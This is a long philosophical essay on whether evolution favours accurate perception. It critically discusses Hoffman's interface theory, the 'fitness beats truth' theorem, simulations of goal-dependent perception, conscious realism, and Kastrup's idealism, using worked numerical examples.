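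The odds against accurate perception depend on treating all possible payoffs as equally likely, but animals face only a small and orderly selection of them. For example, water that is slightly saltier than the best water for a frog's eggs is usually still fairly good for them. If payoffs varied at random from one quantity to the next, perceiving the quantity would be of little use.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

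Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turn the argument into a theorem about two strategies. Both receive the same sensory signals through the same map. Both also know how probable each state of the world is and how much fitness it brings. "Truth" works out which state is most likely to have produced each signal, and picks the signal whose likeliest state has the highest fitness. "Fitness-only" doesn't settle on any one state. For each signal *x*, it averages the fitness *f* of all the states *w* that might have produced it, weighted by their probability:

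*F*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*w*) · P(*w* | *x*)

It then picks the signal with the highest average.

Hoffman and his colleagues give an example with three foods. One is very nourishing, worth 20 points, but rare, with a probability of 1/7. The others are worth 4 and 3 points, and each has a probability of 3/7. An animal has to choose between two signals. After the first signal, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, so the likeliest food is the one worth 4. After the second, they are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15, so the likeliest is the one worth 3. An animal using the Truth strategy compares only the likeliest foods, so it chooses the first signal, which brings 5 points on average. An animal using the Fitness-only strategy compares the average points and chooses the second, which brings 6.6 because the rare food is more likely.

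According to the theorem, if there are *n* possible perceptions, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), taken over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities. This lower bound is 1/3 for 4 perceptions, 0.8 for 11 and 0.98 for 101. In a very large population, a strategy that dominates another eventually drives it to extinction.

Half of the proof is simple. Fitness-only picks whatever has the highest expected fitness, so no other strategy can do better. It does strictly better than Truth unless both pick the same thing, and Prakash and colleagues put the chance of that at 2/(*n* − 1). They assume that a state's probability has no particular relation to the fitness it brings, and they treat the two strategies' picks as unrelated. If the picks are unrelated, the figure is too high, since two independent random picks among *n* things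 agree only once in *n* times. But the picks are often related. When similar states have similar fitness, the fitness of the likeliest state is a good guide to the average, so the two strategies will frequently pick the same thing.

A larger problem is that both strategies have the same perceptions, so the theorem compares two ways of using a signal rather than accurate perceptions with inaccurate ones. It shows that it is unwise to consider only the likeliest explanation of the signal. The Fitness-only strategy even relies on the true probabilities of the three foods, and would choose badly if it had them wrong.

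Prakash and colleagues say they reject this framework themselves, but gave it to both strategies so that the two could compete directly. The abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* states the result conditionally, for anyone who assumes that perception involves inferring states of the objective world. But someone who assumes this can accept the theorem and conclude that animals should keep track of several possible states of the world instead of one.

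### A resource that pays in the middle

The simulations compare different kinds of perception, and a small example shows why interfaces win. Suppose a patch is equally likely to hold any quantity of a resource from 0 to 100. An animal sees two random patches and chooses one. It scores 1 point if the chosen patch holds between 25 and 75, and nothing otherwise.

An animal that sees only two colours might have to choose between two patches. If the colours show whether a patch holds more than 50 units of a resource, they don't help it choose, because half of the patches above 50 benefit the animal and so do half of those below. Its average payoff is 0.5. If the colours instead show whether a patch is beneficial, the animal goes without only when neither patch is, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average payoff is 0.75. These colours carry no information about whether a patch holds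 more than 50 units.

The accurate animal is at a disadvantage because of where its boundary happens to fall. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* criticises one of the published simulations for the same problem, because two of the "veridical" organism's categories met at the best quantity. If the animal here marked "above 25" instead, it would still preserve the order of quantities and would score higher, at 0.625. But an animal with only two colours still does best by marking the quantities that benefit it most.

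Now suppose the animal has a second goal, for which a patch pays only if it holds more than 50. The scores swap. An animal with four colours, one for each quarter of the range, does as well as the better two-colour animal on both goals:

| What the colours mark | Average when 25 to 75 pays | Average when above 50 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Above or below 50 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Between 25 and 75 or not | 0.75 | 0.5 |
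| Each quarter of the range | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The four-colour animal is tuned to fitness as closely as possible. The lowest quarter of the quantity's range helps with neither goal, the next quarter helps with one, the third helps with both, and the highest helps only with the other. To mark everything that matters to it, the animal has to tell all four quarters apart, so it also tracks the quantity.

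### More goals

Hoffman and Singh (2012) considered whether serving many goals would make perception more truthful. They saw no principled reason why it should, but left the question open pending detailed models. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) addressed it in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, using the same 11 quantities and two colours as the earlier simulations.

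Each run began with 1,000 agents, each with a random assignment of colours to quantities. In every generation, agents made 100 choices each and left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations. Agents always had information about which goal applied and could prefer red for one goal and green for another, but a given quantity always looked the same colour to the same agent. Berke and colleagues counted a perceptual system as accurate if each colour covered an unbroken range of quantities, a standard that only about 1% of possible systems meet. They also excluded payoffs that only rise or only fall with quantity, since an interface tuned to those is accurate anyway.

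They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of goals. With one goal, the most common system at the end was accurate in only 8% of runs, and in those largely because the best payoffs happened to lie near one end of the scale. The share of accurate runs rose to 12% with five goals, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. Most of the agents that evolved with 2,000 goals divided the scale almost exactly in the middle.

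A few very different goals have the same effect as hundreds of goals. In further simulations with just two goals, accurate systems won about 10% of the time when the payoffs were almost identical, 91% of the time when the payoffs overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by only a tenth.

Hoffman could answer that people's perceptions change with their goals, so that each goal has its own interface. Berke and colleagues reply that a stick doesn't look different when someone stops wanting to burn it and starts wanting to fight with it. Similarly, two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. Psychologists disagree about how far goals can influence perception, and Berke and colleagues' argument works only to the extent that goals can't.

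Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth*, a March 2026 preprint, proves a similar result mathematically. The proof assumes that an organism uses one fixed perceptual system for all its tasks. If two states of the world differ in a way that matters for tasks the organism regularly faces, the best system gives them different perceptions, as long as it has enough perceptions available. States that never differ in a way that matters can share a perception without making the system perform worse. Dalla Riva calls this "ecological veridicality". With a single task, the result allows the interfaces that Hoffman describes, and new kinds of task can only add to the distinctions an organism needs.

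Berke and colleagues' conclusion that people "perceive the world as it is, after all" is too strong. Their most successful agents can only tell small quantities from large ones, and red does not resemble a small quantity. At best this is weak critical realism about a single scale. Dalla Riva's result does not guarantee even that, because an organism does equally well if its perceptions are swapped around. The four quarters could look green, red, yellow and blue in any order. An organism can therefore distinguish everything it needs to without perceiving which things lie between which others.

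### Whether it ever helps to hide the truth

Hoffman and Prakash also argue that accurate perception takes time and energy, because an animal has to gather information. A gazelle that takes too long is more likely to be eaten. This may be the best reason to expect perception to leave things out.

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the resources perception uses from the effect of making the right distinctions. It works through every possibility in a world with four equally likely states, written 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the task is to name the left-hand digit, a perceiver that only distinguishes the first two states from the last two is always right. A perceiver that confuses 00 with 10 but recognises the other two states has more information on average (1.5 bits against 1), but is right only three times in four. A perceiver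 with less information can therefore do better if it makes the distinction the task requires.

Adding distinctions to the ones a perceiver already has never makes it do worse, because it can ignore them. In 135 such comparisons, the more discerning perceiver did better in 90 and equally well in 45. Subtracting points for each bit of information can reverse the order. For example, a perceiver to whom all four states look alike is right half the time, and one that can tell state 11 from the other three is right three-quarters of the time. The less discerning one scores higher only if the penalty is more than about 0.31 points per bit. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues don't present this as a direct test of the "fitness beats truth" theorem, which concerns different strategies. But it suggests that hiding the truth is an advantage only when perception is limited or carries a penalty.

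The resources that perception requires don't always count against accuracy either. With two colours, an accurate system needs one boundary on the scale, while an interface for a payoff that peaks in the middle needs two. Berke and colleagues note that the accurate system may therefore be easier to build. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, Angelucci et al. consider information that puts an organism at an immediate disadvantage but increases its fitness in the long run, and their model favours partly accurate perception.

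An animal also needs to know what to do about a bad situation. Dalla Riva recounts an argument by the vision scientist Barton Anderson that an animal couldn't tell this from an interface tuned only to payoffs. Too little salt and too much are both bad, so they would look the same, but the animal needs to find more salt in the first case and avoid it in the second.

In 2019, the philosopher Manolo Martínez published a family of counterexamples to Hoffman's argument, in which information is useful only when an animal combines several signals. Suppose an animal needs a total of 100 to 150 units of a resource. If it already has 75 stored in its stomach, the patches worth visiting hold 25 to 75. If it has 50 stored, they hold 50 to 100. Its eyes alone can't distinguish the patches worth visiting, because that depends on how much it has stored. But they can detect the quantity in each patch, which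 the animal can then add to the stored amount.

How much accuracy an animal needs probably depends on what it is doing. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), which deals with bees and bats, says that shortcuts are good enough in some cases, but that in others, including visual perception, an animal needs an accurate internal model. Berke and colleagues allow that the interface theory may be right about dung beetles.

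### What a perception is supposed to report

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects that Hoffman misdefines accuracy. The four strategies make accuracy depend on whether perceptions resemble the world or preserve its structure. On the newspaper model, it depends on what an experience represents, which the map from *W* to *X* doesn't settle by itself. People can use the word "green" to say something true even though the word isn't green.

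Suppose a patch's colour represents to the two-colour animal that the patch offers a good payoff. Then the animal perceives accurately whenever the patch does offer one, and by Hoffman's own argument natural selection will make this happen often. The contest would be between an animal that is right about payoffs and one that is right about quantities, so it would not support the idea that selection favours falsehood.

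Selection could favour inaccurate perception in other ways. A contributor to a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) mentions Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that perceives a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and is more likely to survive as a result. This perception is inaccurate by Cohen's standard because it misrepresents the distance. But we can say so only because we have a view about what the animal's perception represents.

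Hoffman replies in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019) that perceptual experiences don't accurately represent fitness either. He calls them "satisficing" solutions, which only have to give an organism more fitness points than its competitors get. In *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, an earlier reply to other critics, Singh and Prakash maintain that their classification of strategies covers every definition of accurate perception.

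The rejoinder shows that perceptions may be imperfect guides to fitness, but an imperfect guide can still be right most of the time. The rejoinder is also hard to reconcile with Hoffman and Prakash's 2014 concession that perceptions give "genuine information about fitness" and that fitness can count as an aspect of objective reality.

A better answer for Hoffman is that fitness depends on the organism, its state and what it is doing, as well as on the world. A steak is good for a hungry lion but not for a cow. Being right about fitness is therefore not the same as being right about what things are like apart from us. That is true, but the steak's capacity to nourish a lion is also an objective fact about it. Perception can be mostly accurate, as Cohen holds, and still reveal little about the nature of things, as Hoffman holds.

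Shimon Edelman, who also criticised Hoffman's account of accuracy, emphasised relations. Perceptions might, for example, be accurate about which things are alike without resembling any of them. Hoffman's classification counts this view as weak critical realism. But anyone who holds it must say which relations have to match, as Newman's objection to Russell also showed. For example, the colours seen by the animal that tracks benefit scramble the order of quantities but perfectly preserve the order from worse to better.

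### The stick as an icon

Some of Hoffman and Prakash's remarks about icons come close to conceding both that accuracy becomes meaningless and that it becomes automatic, as the charge has it. They call it a "category error" to ask whether a desktop icon's properties are true of the file. They also say that an organism that perceives a lion really perceives one, in the same sense that someone with a headache really has a headache. In that sense, nobody can be wrong about a lion, and no two people can perceive the same one.

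They can say more, because they also hold that something in *W* triggers the perception. The four strategies then give accuracy a definite meaning, and perceptions can easily be inaccurate. But if accuracy requires resemblance, Ann's and Ben's perceptions are both inaccurate, because on the interface theory nothing outside them is bent or straight. This isn't meaningless or trivial, but it gives no reason to prefer what Ben feels to what Ann sees.

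Usefulness provides a reason, as it does for Dharmakīrti. If people only pushed sticks through pipes, "straight" might mean no more than "goes through pipes". But people also lean on sticks, throw them, measure with them and build with them, in and out of water. Ann's perception is inaccurate because a stick with the shape she sees would behave differently in nearly all these tasks. The same thing in *W* triggers what Ann sees and what Ben feels, so their perceptions also have a common target, even if each person has a private icon.

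How closely the perceived shape matches anything in *W* depends on what *W* is like. We can't learn what *W* is like from the simulations, because the programmers decided in advance that it contained quantities in a certain order. They could then check each agent's perceptions against *W*, which nobody can do for human beings.

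## Hoffman's conscious realism: a world made of conscious agents

Hoffman's evolutionary argument leaves open what lies behind the icons. In *Conscious Realism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Hoffman (2008) proposes *conscious realism*, the view that whatever exists independently of a particular observer's perceptions consists entirely of "conscious agents" and their experiences. A person could accept either the interface theory or conscious realism without the other. Hoffman accepts both, but if reality consists of experience, and people have experiences all the time, it is less clear how perception could hide reality from them.

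### What a conscious agent is

Hoffman and Prakash define a conscious agent as having a set *X* of possible experiences, a set *G* of possible actions, and three "channels" that connect it to the world *W*. The perception channel *P* leads from states of the world to experiences, the decision channel *D* from experiences to actions, and the action channel *A* from actions to new states of the world. Each channel is a table of probabilities. For example, *D* gives the probability of each action for each possible experience. A counter, *N*, records how many times the agent has completed this cycle of perception, decision and action.

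This definition doesn't mention feeling, and a thermostat with some randomness in it could satisfy it. Hoffman and Prakash reply that a formalism can describe conscious things even if it also fits unconscious ones, just as the integers can count both apples and oranges. That is fair, but it means the mathematics can't show that the world consists of experience. Conscious realism adds the hypothesis that *W* consists entirely of conscious agents.

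The agents are different from the things people see. A panpsychist thinks that the particles in a stick have experiences, but Hoffman thinks that the stick and its particles are both icons, which exist only while somebody perceives them. In his view, what has existed for much longer than human beings is a system of interacting agents, not the sun and the planets. The Trace Institute's *Whitepaper*, a 2026 draft from an organisation that develops Hoffman's theory, compares conscious realism to Chalmers's realist idealism. The comparison is only partly right, because Hoffman is a realist about the agents but doesn't think that physical things exist when nobody perceives them.

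On this view, a human being is a large network of simpler agents, so Hoffman has to explain how many subjects could make up one. In *Fusions of Consciousness*, Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner (2023) start with one agent that experiences only red and another that experiences only green. Together they count as a single agent with two possible experiences. Let *x* be the probability that green follows red, and *y* the probability that red follows green. If *x* + *y* = 1, the chance of red coming next is the same whatever came before. The paper proposes that the two agents then fuse into a simpler one with a new experience. The algebra shows that two sequences can become statistically indistinguishable from one, but not that anybody is now having a single experience, or what that experience is like.

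### Two agents and a noisy signal

The smallest world with anything to perceive contains two agents, and each is the rest of the world for the other. Because each agent's perceptions come from the other's actions, Hoffman and Prakash identify agent 1's perception channel with agent 2's action channel, and vice versa (*P*₁ = *A*₂ and *P*₂ = *A*₁). The two agents' counters must also stay synchronized.

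To take an invented example, suppose that agent 2 is calm or alarmed with equal chance at each step, whatever agent 1 does. It keeps quiet when calm and shouts when alarmed. Agent 1 can see only green or red, and the channel between them flips the signal 10% of the time:

| What agent 2 does | Chance that agent 1 sees green | Chance that agent 1 sees red |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet (calm) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
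| Shouts (alarmed) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Before agent 1 sees anything, agent 2 is equally likely to be calm or alarmed, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If agent 1 sees red, there is a 90% chance that agent 2 is alarmed. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and it is the same if agent 1 sees green. Each perception therefore provides about 0.53 bits of information about agent 2's experience, even though seeing red is nothing like being alarmed.

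Everything in this world is an experience or something an agent does, yet it seems that perception can still be accurate or inaccurate. Agent 1's perceptions are about an experience that exists and isn't its own, and they are wrong one time in ten. Agent 1 can't tell from the colour alone which ones are wrong.

But to call those cases errors, we have to assume that red stands for alarm. If red stands for calm, the same perceptions are wrong nine times in ten. The amount of information is 0.53 bits either way, so we can't use it to decide which colour is correct. It would also be 0.53 bits if we rewired the channel so that alarm usually made agent 1 see green.

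Something else has to determine whether agent 1's red experience is accurate. By Chalmers's ordinary standard, it is accurate if the thing that normally causes red experiences is present, which here is agent 2's alarm. One could also look at what agent 1 does. If it hides when it sees red, and hiding is useful only when agent 2 is alarmed, then red works as a sign of alarm. Both standards are reasonable, but neither is part of the definition of a conscious agent. They would also work equally well for two thermostats, so what makes agent 1 right or wrong has little to do with whether the world is made of experience.

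### Whether belonging to the world is enough

If conscious realism is true, every perception is itself a piece of reality. In Hoffman's classification, a strong critical realist holds that an organism's perceptions *X* are part of the world *W*. Conscious realism may seem to make everyone a successful strong critical realist just by existing.

It does not, because the definition has a second condition. In *Consciousness and the Interface Theory of Perception*, Hoffman requires *P* to be the identity function on the part of the world that the organism perceives, which means the organism's perception has to be the same state as that part of the world. Agent 1's red experience belongs to the two-agent world, but the state that normally produces it is alarm, which is a different state from red.

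Strictly speaking, even the first condition is doubtful. A state of the two-agent world has to specify what both agents are experiencing, such as agent 1 seeing red while agent 2 is alarmed. Agent 1's red is only one component of such a state, not a state of the world itself. Both conditions would hold trivially if agent 1's perception were its own target. Hoffman and Prakash are more careful. They say that what lies outside an agent is *W* without that agent, and that no other agent can directly experience what that agent experiences. An agent's own experiences are therefore never literally among the things outside it.

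An agent's perceptions could still be *like* the things outside it. In a modified version of the example, agent 2 also sees green or red, and agent 1 usually sees whichever colour agent 2 sees. Agent 1's perceptions would then resemble their target as closely as anything could. Berkeley thought that an idea could resemble only another idea, and a world of agents contains plenty of other ideas for it to resemble. Conscious realism therefore makes this kind of resemblance easier to understand than it would be in a world of matter.

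So Hoffman's two theories are consistent, but the interface theory is a more limited claim than it first seems. When somebody looks at a stone, their experience of something grey and solid is probably unlike the experiences of whatever agents are responsible for it. Hoffman thinks some agents have experiences no human has ever imagined. But people know at least one part of reality, their own experiences, without perceiving it through an icon. Hoffman and Prakash deny that this makes people infallible about those experiences, and cite change blindness as evidence.

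*Fusions of Consciousness* places the distortion in how people classify what they experience. In the 2023 theory, a collection of subsets of *X* represents the agent's concepts, and Hoffman and colleagues think these concepts almost certainly match no true structure of reality. One of their examples is the division of things into living and non-living. On this account, people really have their experiences but are mistaken in supposing that the categories they sort them into exist in nature.

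### Observers that watch part of a process

*Traces of Consciousness* (2024) gives an account of observation that is more exact and harder to reconcile with the interface theory. The paper combines an agent's three channels into one table, *Q*, which gives the probability that any one of its experiences will be followed by any other. One agent observes another if its table is a *trace* of the other's table. A trace describes how a process would look to somebody who attended to only some of its states.

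In one of the paper's examples, a process has three states, which we can call red, green and blue. Whatever came before, the next state is red with probability 0.25, green with probability 0.5 and blue with probability 0.25. An observer who skips blue sees red next a third of the time and green two-thirds, so green is still twice as common as red. The paper proves that if a process can eventually get from each of its states to every other, an observer who skips some states sees the rest in the same long-run proportions as in the full process.

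An observer of this kind experiences red when the observed process is in its red state. Its experiences are identical to a subset of the other agent's. This looks very much like the strong critical realism that Hoffman thinks evolution rules out, since the observer misses part of the truth but perceives the rest as it is.

The Trace Institute says that a trace generally gives no information about the underlying process, because infinitely many larger processes could have produced it. But it also says that only a specific set of larger processes could have done so, which means a trace does give some information, because an observer can rule out all the others. In the example, the observer can rule out every process in which red is as common as green.

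The definition creates a more serious problem for accuracy because it rules out observing an agent badly. An agent whose table isn't a trace of another agent's table doesn't observe that agent at all. Suppose Ann's experiences of seeing a bent stick and Ben's experiences of feeling a straight one are both traces of one larger process. Then each observes the process perfectly, as far as their own states go, and nothing makes Ann's experience less accurate than Ben's. If accuracy were just observation in this sense, it would be automatic after all.

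*Traces of Consciousness* describes this as an ideal theory, because a perfect trace requires an infinite amount of watching and real observers have only samples. In another of its examples, a three-step sample makes it look as if the first state is always followed by the second, when the true probability is 0.45. Real observers can therefore be wrong in the way a pollster who has spoken to three voters may be wrong, and they can expect to do better by watching for longer. Watching for longer doesn't help in the same way with Ann's stick, which will still look bent to her.

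The whitepaper sketches an extension, "recursive trace logic", in which agents also switch between sets of states to reduce their surprise. Surprise is measured against the full process, which might give an agent something to be persistently wrong about. So far the whitepaper gives only the general structure of this idea. The whitepaper also reduces an agent to its experiences, the table *Q* and a counter, so the definition no longer includes a separate perception channel connecting an experience to what it is an experience of.

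### Perceiving other people's minds

Hoffman thinks some icons reveal more than others. When he looks at a person, his icon indicates that he is dealing with a conscious agent, which on his view is true. When he looks at a rock, he is also dealing with conscious agents, but the icon reveals almost nothing about them. He gives the example of looking in a mirror, where the face doesn't show that its owner has a migraine or is enjoying a melody. Other people have to infer such things from smiles, frowns and words, and Hoffman accepts that these inferences can always be wrong.

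Philip Goff objects that Hoffman isn't entitled to assume that other conscious agents exist. People judge each other's emotions using a capacity that evolved by natural selection, as their senses did. If that origin is a reason to distrust the senses, it is equally a reason to distrust the judgement that somebody who is crying is sad. Goff thinks we would then have to doubt that other people are conscious at all, a conclusion he considers absurd enough to refute the argument.

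Hoffman and colleagues answer that their argument has two separate steps. Evolutionary theory shows only that the senses are an interface, not what they are an interface to. The second step is a proposal that they are an interface to conscious agents. If that is true, experiences lead to actions through the decision channel, so behaviour expresses experience, and our interface can give us "real access" to some of what others experience. They add that believing other people to be zombies would probably be bad for our survival.

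The last point doesn't help, since Hoffman's whole argument is that beliefs and perceptions can help us survive without being true. The rest of the answer shows only that people could perceive each other's feelings in a world of agents, not that they do. In the example with two agents, suppose that agent 2 tosses a coin to decide whether to shout. Agent 1 still gets 0.53 bits of information about the shouting, but none about whether agent 2 is alarmed. To learn about someone's experience from their behaviour, we need to know something about how they make decisions.

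Hoffman and colleagues assume that people who share our evolutionary history are roughly like us in this respect, but another of Hoffman's arguments makes that assumption less secure. Hoffman imagines that Jack and Jill both call tomatoes "red" and limes "green", although tomatoes give Jill the experience that limes give Jack. He uses a theorem to argue that such a swap is always possible, however complicated the experiences are, and that no experiment on behaviour or the brain could reveal it. If so, Jack could be wrong about what Jill experiences when she looks at a tomato, even though they never disagree about anything. He could still be right about which of her experiences are alike and which are different, because the swap preserves those relations. Perception of other minds might then be accurate about the structure of their experiences but not about their quality, much as perception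 of matter is on Russell's theory.

### Whether the argument refutes itself

Critics complain that Hoffman relies on biology, neuroscience and laboratory experiments to conclude that organisms, brains and laboratories don't exist when nobody perceives them. The theory of natural selection ordinarily describes organisms competing for food in space and time. If these are all icons, it isn't obvious what the theory could describe. Hoffman and Prakash reproduce one critic's objection that, by their own reasoning, natural selection is not true, so readers needn't accept anything they derive from it.

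This is too quick, because people can argue from premises they don't believe. Hoffman can say that *if* human beings evolved as biologists think, their perceptions almost certainly don't match the world. Anyone who accepts both ordinary biology and the accuracy of perception would then have a problem, whatever Hoffman believes. But this argument only shows that the two beliefs conflict, so it doesn't support the interface theory for someone who gives up the biology.

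Hoffman and Prakash therefore try to keep the part of evolutionary theory they need. They say that natural selection is, at its core, an abstract procedure of variation, selection and retention. This "universal Darwinism" doesn't require genes or bodies, and could apply to anything that varies and persists. They plan to apply it to conscious agents, which would compete for information as organisms compete for food.

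They also expect to recover ordinary evolutionary theory from a deeper theory of agents. Hoffman compares this to how a law of physics can survive as a limiting case of a more general law. A dinosaur bone would be an icon that people construct when they interact with a very old system of agents. The standard account of dinosaurs would be how that system's history appears in human terms. Hoffman and Prakash describe current theories as ladders that scientists climb to reach better ones and can then kick away.

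Scientists do often reason like this, so using evolutionary theory isn't self-defeating. But when physicists derive Newton's laws as a limiting case of relativity, they can say which of Newton's results still hold, and how accurately. Hoffman needs the result that selection favours useful perceptions over true ones. To keep relying on it, he would have to show that it also holds in the theory of agents, and nobody has yet derived evolution from that theory.

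*Fusions of Consciousness* makes this harder to accept without argument. In it, Hoffman and colleagues ask whether the whole evolutionary framework might be an artefact of how the agents' world appears in space and time, while the agents themselves neither face scarce resources nor compete. If so, there may be no selection among agents for universal Darwinism to describe. Evolution would then be part of the interface, and it would be unclear why we should rely on an argument based on evolution to learn how the interface relates to what lies behind it.

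A related worry is that an argument against trusting human faculties must also count against the logic and mathematics it uses. Hoffman and colleagues reply that each faculty needs separate study, and that selection favors some skill at reasoning. Two bites of a pear bring more benefit than one, so counting correctly is useful even if the pear is only an icon. This is a good defense of arithmetic, but biologists also relied on observations of fossils, finches and flies to arrive at evolutionary theory. Those observations are evidence about the past only if differences among the icons reflect differences in whatever produced them.

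Hoffman treats brains in the same way. A magnetic pulse to a visual area called V4 can temporarily remove the colour from half of what a person sees, which seems to show that the brain produces colour experience. Hoffman and colleagues compare the brain to a racket in a virtual tennis game, where a computer controls both the racket and the ball, even though the racket seems to send the ball over the net. In their view, the magnet and the brain are likewise how certain agents affecting others looks to an experimenter. But they also want scientists to "reverse engineer" neurons to learn about the reality behind them, which would be hopeless if the icons preserved nothing of its structure.

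### Two sticks and one computer

If icons are private, Ann and Ben don't perceive the same stick. Hoffman says that when he hands somebody a glass of water, there are two glasses, one in his experience and one in theirs. The philosopher John Searle had argued that people can't talk about "this glass of water" unless they both perceive one public glass. Hoffman replies with the example of two tennis players, Bob and Tom, who wear virtual-reality helmets. They can agree that Tom hit "the ball" out of court, although each has only his own experience of a ball. The computer coordinates those experiences, so the players don't need a public ball.

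Hoffman mentions that the computer contains registers "corresponding to the positions of racquet and ball", though nothing in it is round, yellow or flying through the air. As the ball moves to the left, the numbers in a register might steadily fall. If so, the players' experiences match the computer in structure, at least for position. This is the weak critical realism that Hoffman says evolution would almost certainly not produce.

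The registers also explain how a player could be wrong. If a fault in Bob's helmet makes him see the ball land out when the computer has recorded it as in, Bob's experience is inaccurate and Tom's is accurate. It doesn't matter which of them is more confident, or how many spectators' helmets have the same fault.

Conscious realism could treat the stick similarly. Ann's icon is bent and Ben's is straight, but the same system of agents produces both. If something in that system works like a register for shape, Ben could be right and Ann wrong, even though no agent in the system is long, thin or made of wood. Hoffman would have a good account of error, but he would have to give up the claim that perceptions of shape don't match reality even in structure. If nothing in the system works this way, he can still prefer Ben's icon because it is more useful, but he would have to explain why straight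 icons are so reliable for so many purposes when nothing in the system corresponds to shape.

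## One world-wide experience: Kastrup and Yetter-Chappell

The computer in Hoffman's tennis game gives both players one ball to be right or wrong about. Some idealists, including Bernardo Kastrup and Helen Yetter-Chappell, give the computer's role to a single vast experience. Both think that a stick in a river exists whether or not any person or animal perceives it, but they disagree about what perceiving it involves. In *Reality is not what it seems*, Kastrup says we reflexively suppose that the world itself consists of the colours, melodies and scents we perceive, and he thinks this reflex misleads us. In *Reality is the tapestry of perception*, Yetter-Chappell (2024) objects that materialists strip the world of these same qualities, and she wants to restore them.

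### A universal mind and its alters

In *The Universe in Consciousness*, Kastrup (2018) proposes that there is only one consciousness and that every experience is something it does, as a dance is something a dancer does. He rejects the panpsychist's inference that minds consist of tiny parts because bodies do. Physicists find that whatever we perceive breaks down into particles, but Kastrup compares the panpsychist to someone who sees a person on television and concludes that the person consists of pixels. The pixels belong to the image, and he thinks particles likewise belong to how things look.

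Kastrup then has to explain why there seem to be many minds. His model is *dissociation*, a breakdown in the normal links among a person's thoughts, memories and feelings. Normally, each of these can call up any other, directly or through a chain of others. In dissociation, a cluster of them loses its links with the rest. In the most severe form, dissociative identity disorder (DID), one patient has several centres of awareness, called "alters". Kastrup thinks every living thing, from amoebas to people, is an alter of the universal mind. Stones and rivers, in his view, are how the universal mind's other experiences, which he calls "thoughts" for short, look to an alter, rather than alters themselves.

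On this account, perception began with the first living thing. Before that, the universal mind had thoughts but perceived nothing. Once an alter formed, the thoughts outside it could no longer call up the thoughts inside it, but they could still disturb its boundary, as two sets of waves interfere where they meet. Perception is the alter's experience of this disturbance. From outside, the boundary looks like skin, eyes and ears.

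Ann and Ben are separate minds within one world-wide experience. The same thoughts surround them both, so their perceptions agree. Neither can change the river by wishing, because each person's will is cut off from those thoughts.

Kastrup decides where an alter ends partly by looking at bodies, which seems to conflict with his point about pixels. If we can't learn anything about the structure of a mind from particles, it isn't obvious why we could from skin. He answers that people know from their own experience that they feel what touches their skin, and that they can move their arms but not their chairs just by intending to. But nobody knows from their own experience where an amoeba's feelings stop, so for amoebas he has to rely on their behavior and metabolism.

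A stick has no such boundary. Following the philosopher Freya Mathews, Kastrup holds that we draw the boundaries between lifeless things largely for convenience. A car needs fuel, air and a road as much as it needs spark plugs, so we could count them all as parts of the car. The universal mind may therefore contain no separate thought for this stick. People could still be wrong about the stick's shape, just as they can be wrong about a county's shape even though its borders are a convention.

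### Why perceptions would be coded

Kastrup compares perception to a dashboard. A pilot in thick cloud can fly safely by dials that look nothing like mountains or weather. Kastrup has two reasons for thinking perceptions are coded in this way. One is Hoffman's interface theory. The other comes from mathematical work by Karl Friston, Biswa Sengupta and Gennaro Auletta on organisms with a "Markov blanket", a boundary through which anything outside must act to affect anything inside.

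Such an organism has two conflicting goals. Its inner states must reflect its surroundings, or it could not act sensibly. It must also keep its entropy low, where entropy measures how widely its states vary. A human body, for example, survives only within a narrow range of temperatures. Suppose the surroundings can be in any of 16 equally likely states, which is 4 bits of entropy. An organism that mirrored them perfectly would need 16 equally likely inner states, so it would also have 4 bits. If it registered only which half of the 16 states the surroundings were in, it would have 1 bit. Real surroundings vary without clear limit, and Kastrup concludes that a perfect mirror of them would dissolve into "an entropic soup". Organisms must therefore represent their surroundings in a compressed code.

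This is a good argument that perception leaves out a great deal, but not a good argument that what remains is unlike the original. A thumbnail contains far less information than the full photograph but can have the same colours. The argument is compatible with an alter perceiving a few of the surrounding thoughts exactly as they are.

The case for a difference in quality therefore depends on Hoffman, and Kastrup's two reasons do not fit together well. Friston and his colleagues require inner states to reflect outer ones, and Kastrup accepts that perceptions must correspond to the thoughts behind them. But Hoffman thinks that natural selection almost never preserves even the structure of what lies outside. Kastrup needs only the weaker claim that perceptions feel different from what they represent.

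Kastrup does have one example in which we know something about both an experience and how it looks from outside. Suppose Ann watches a scan of Ben's brain while he runs his hand along the stick. On Kastrup's view, Ben's brain is what Ben's experience looks like from across the boundary. The patches on the screen are nothing like the feel of wet wood, yet Ann can learn something about that feeling from them. This view would also explain why changes in the brain go with changes in experience. But a materialist can describe the same scan as showing the cause of Ben's experience, so the scan doesn't favour Kastrup's view. His view also implies that the workings of the liver are the appearance of some experience. He replies that people have experiences they can't report, even to themselves, which may be true but makes this part of the theory hard to test.

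### When a dial reads wrongly

An aircraft's altimeter usually measures air pressure and converts it into a height. If the weather changes and the pressure drops, the altimeter will show the plane as higher than it is until the pilot resets it. The instrument has responded correctly to the air pressure, but its reading is wrong because it is supposed to show height.

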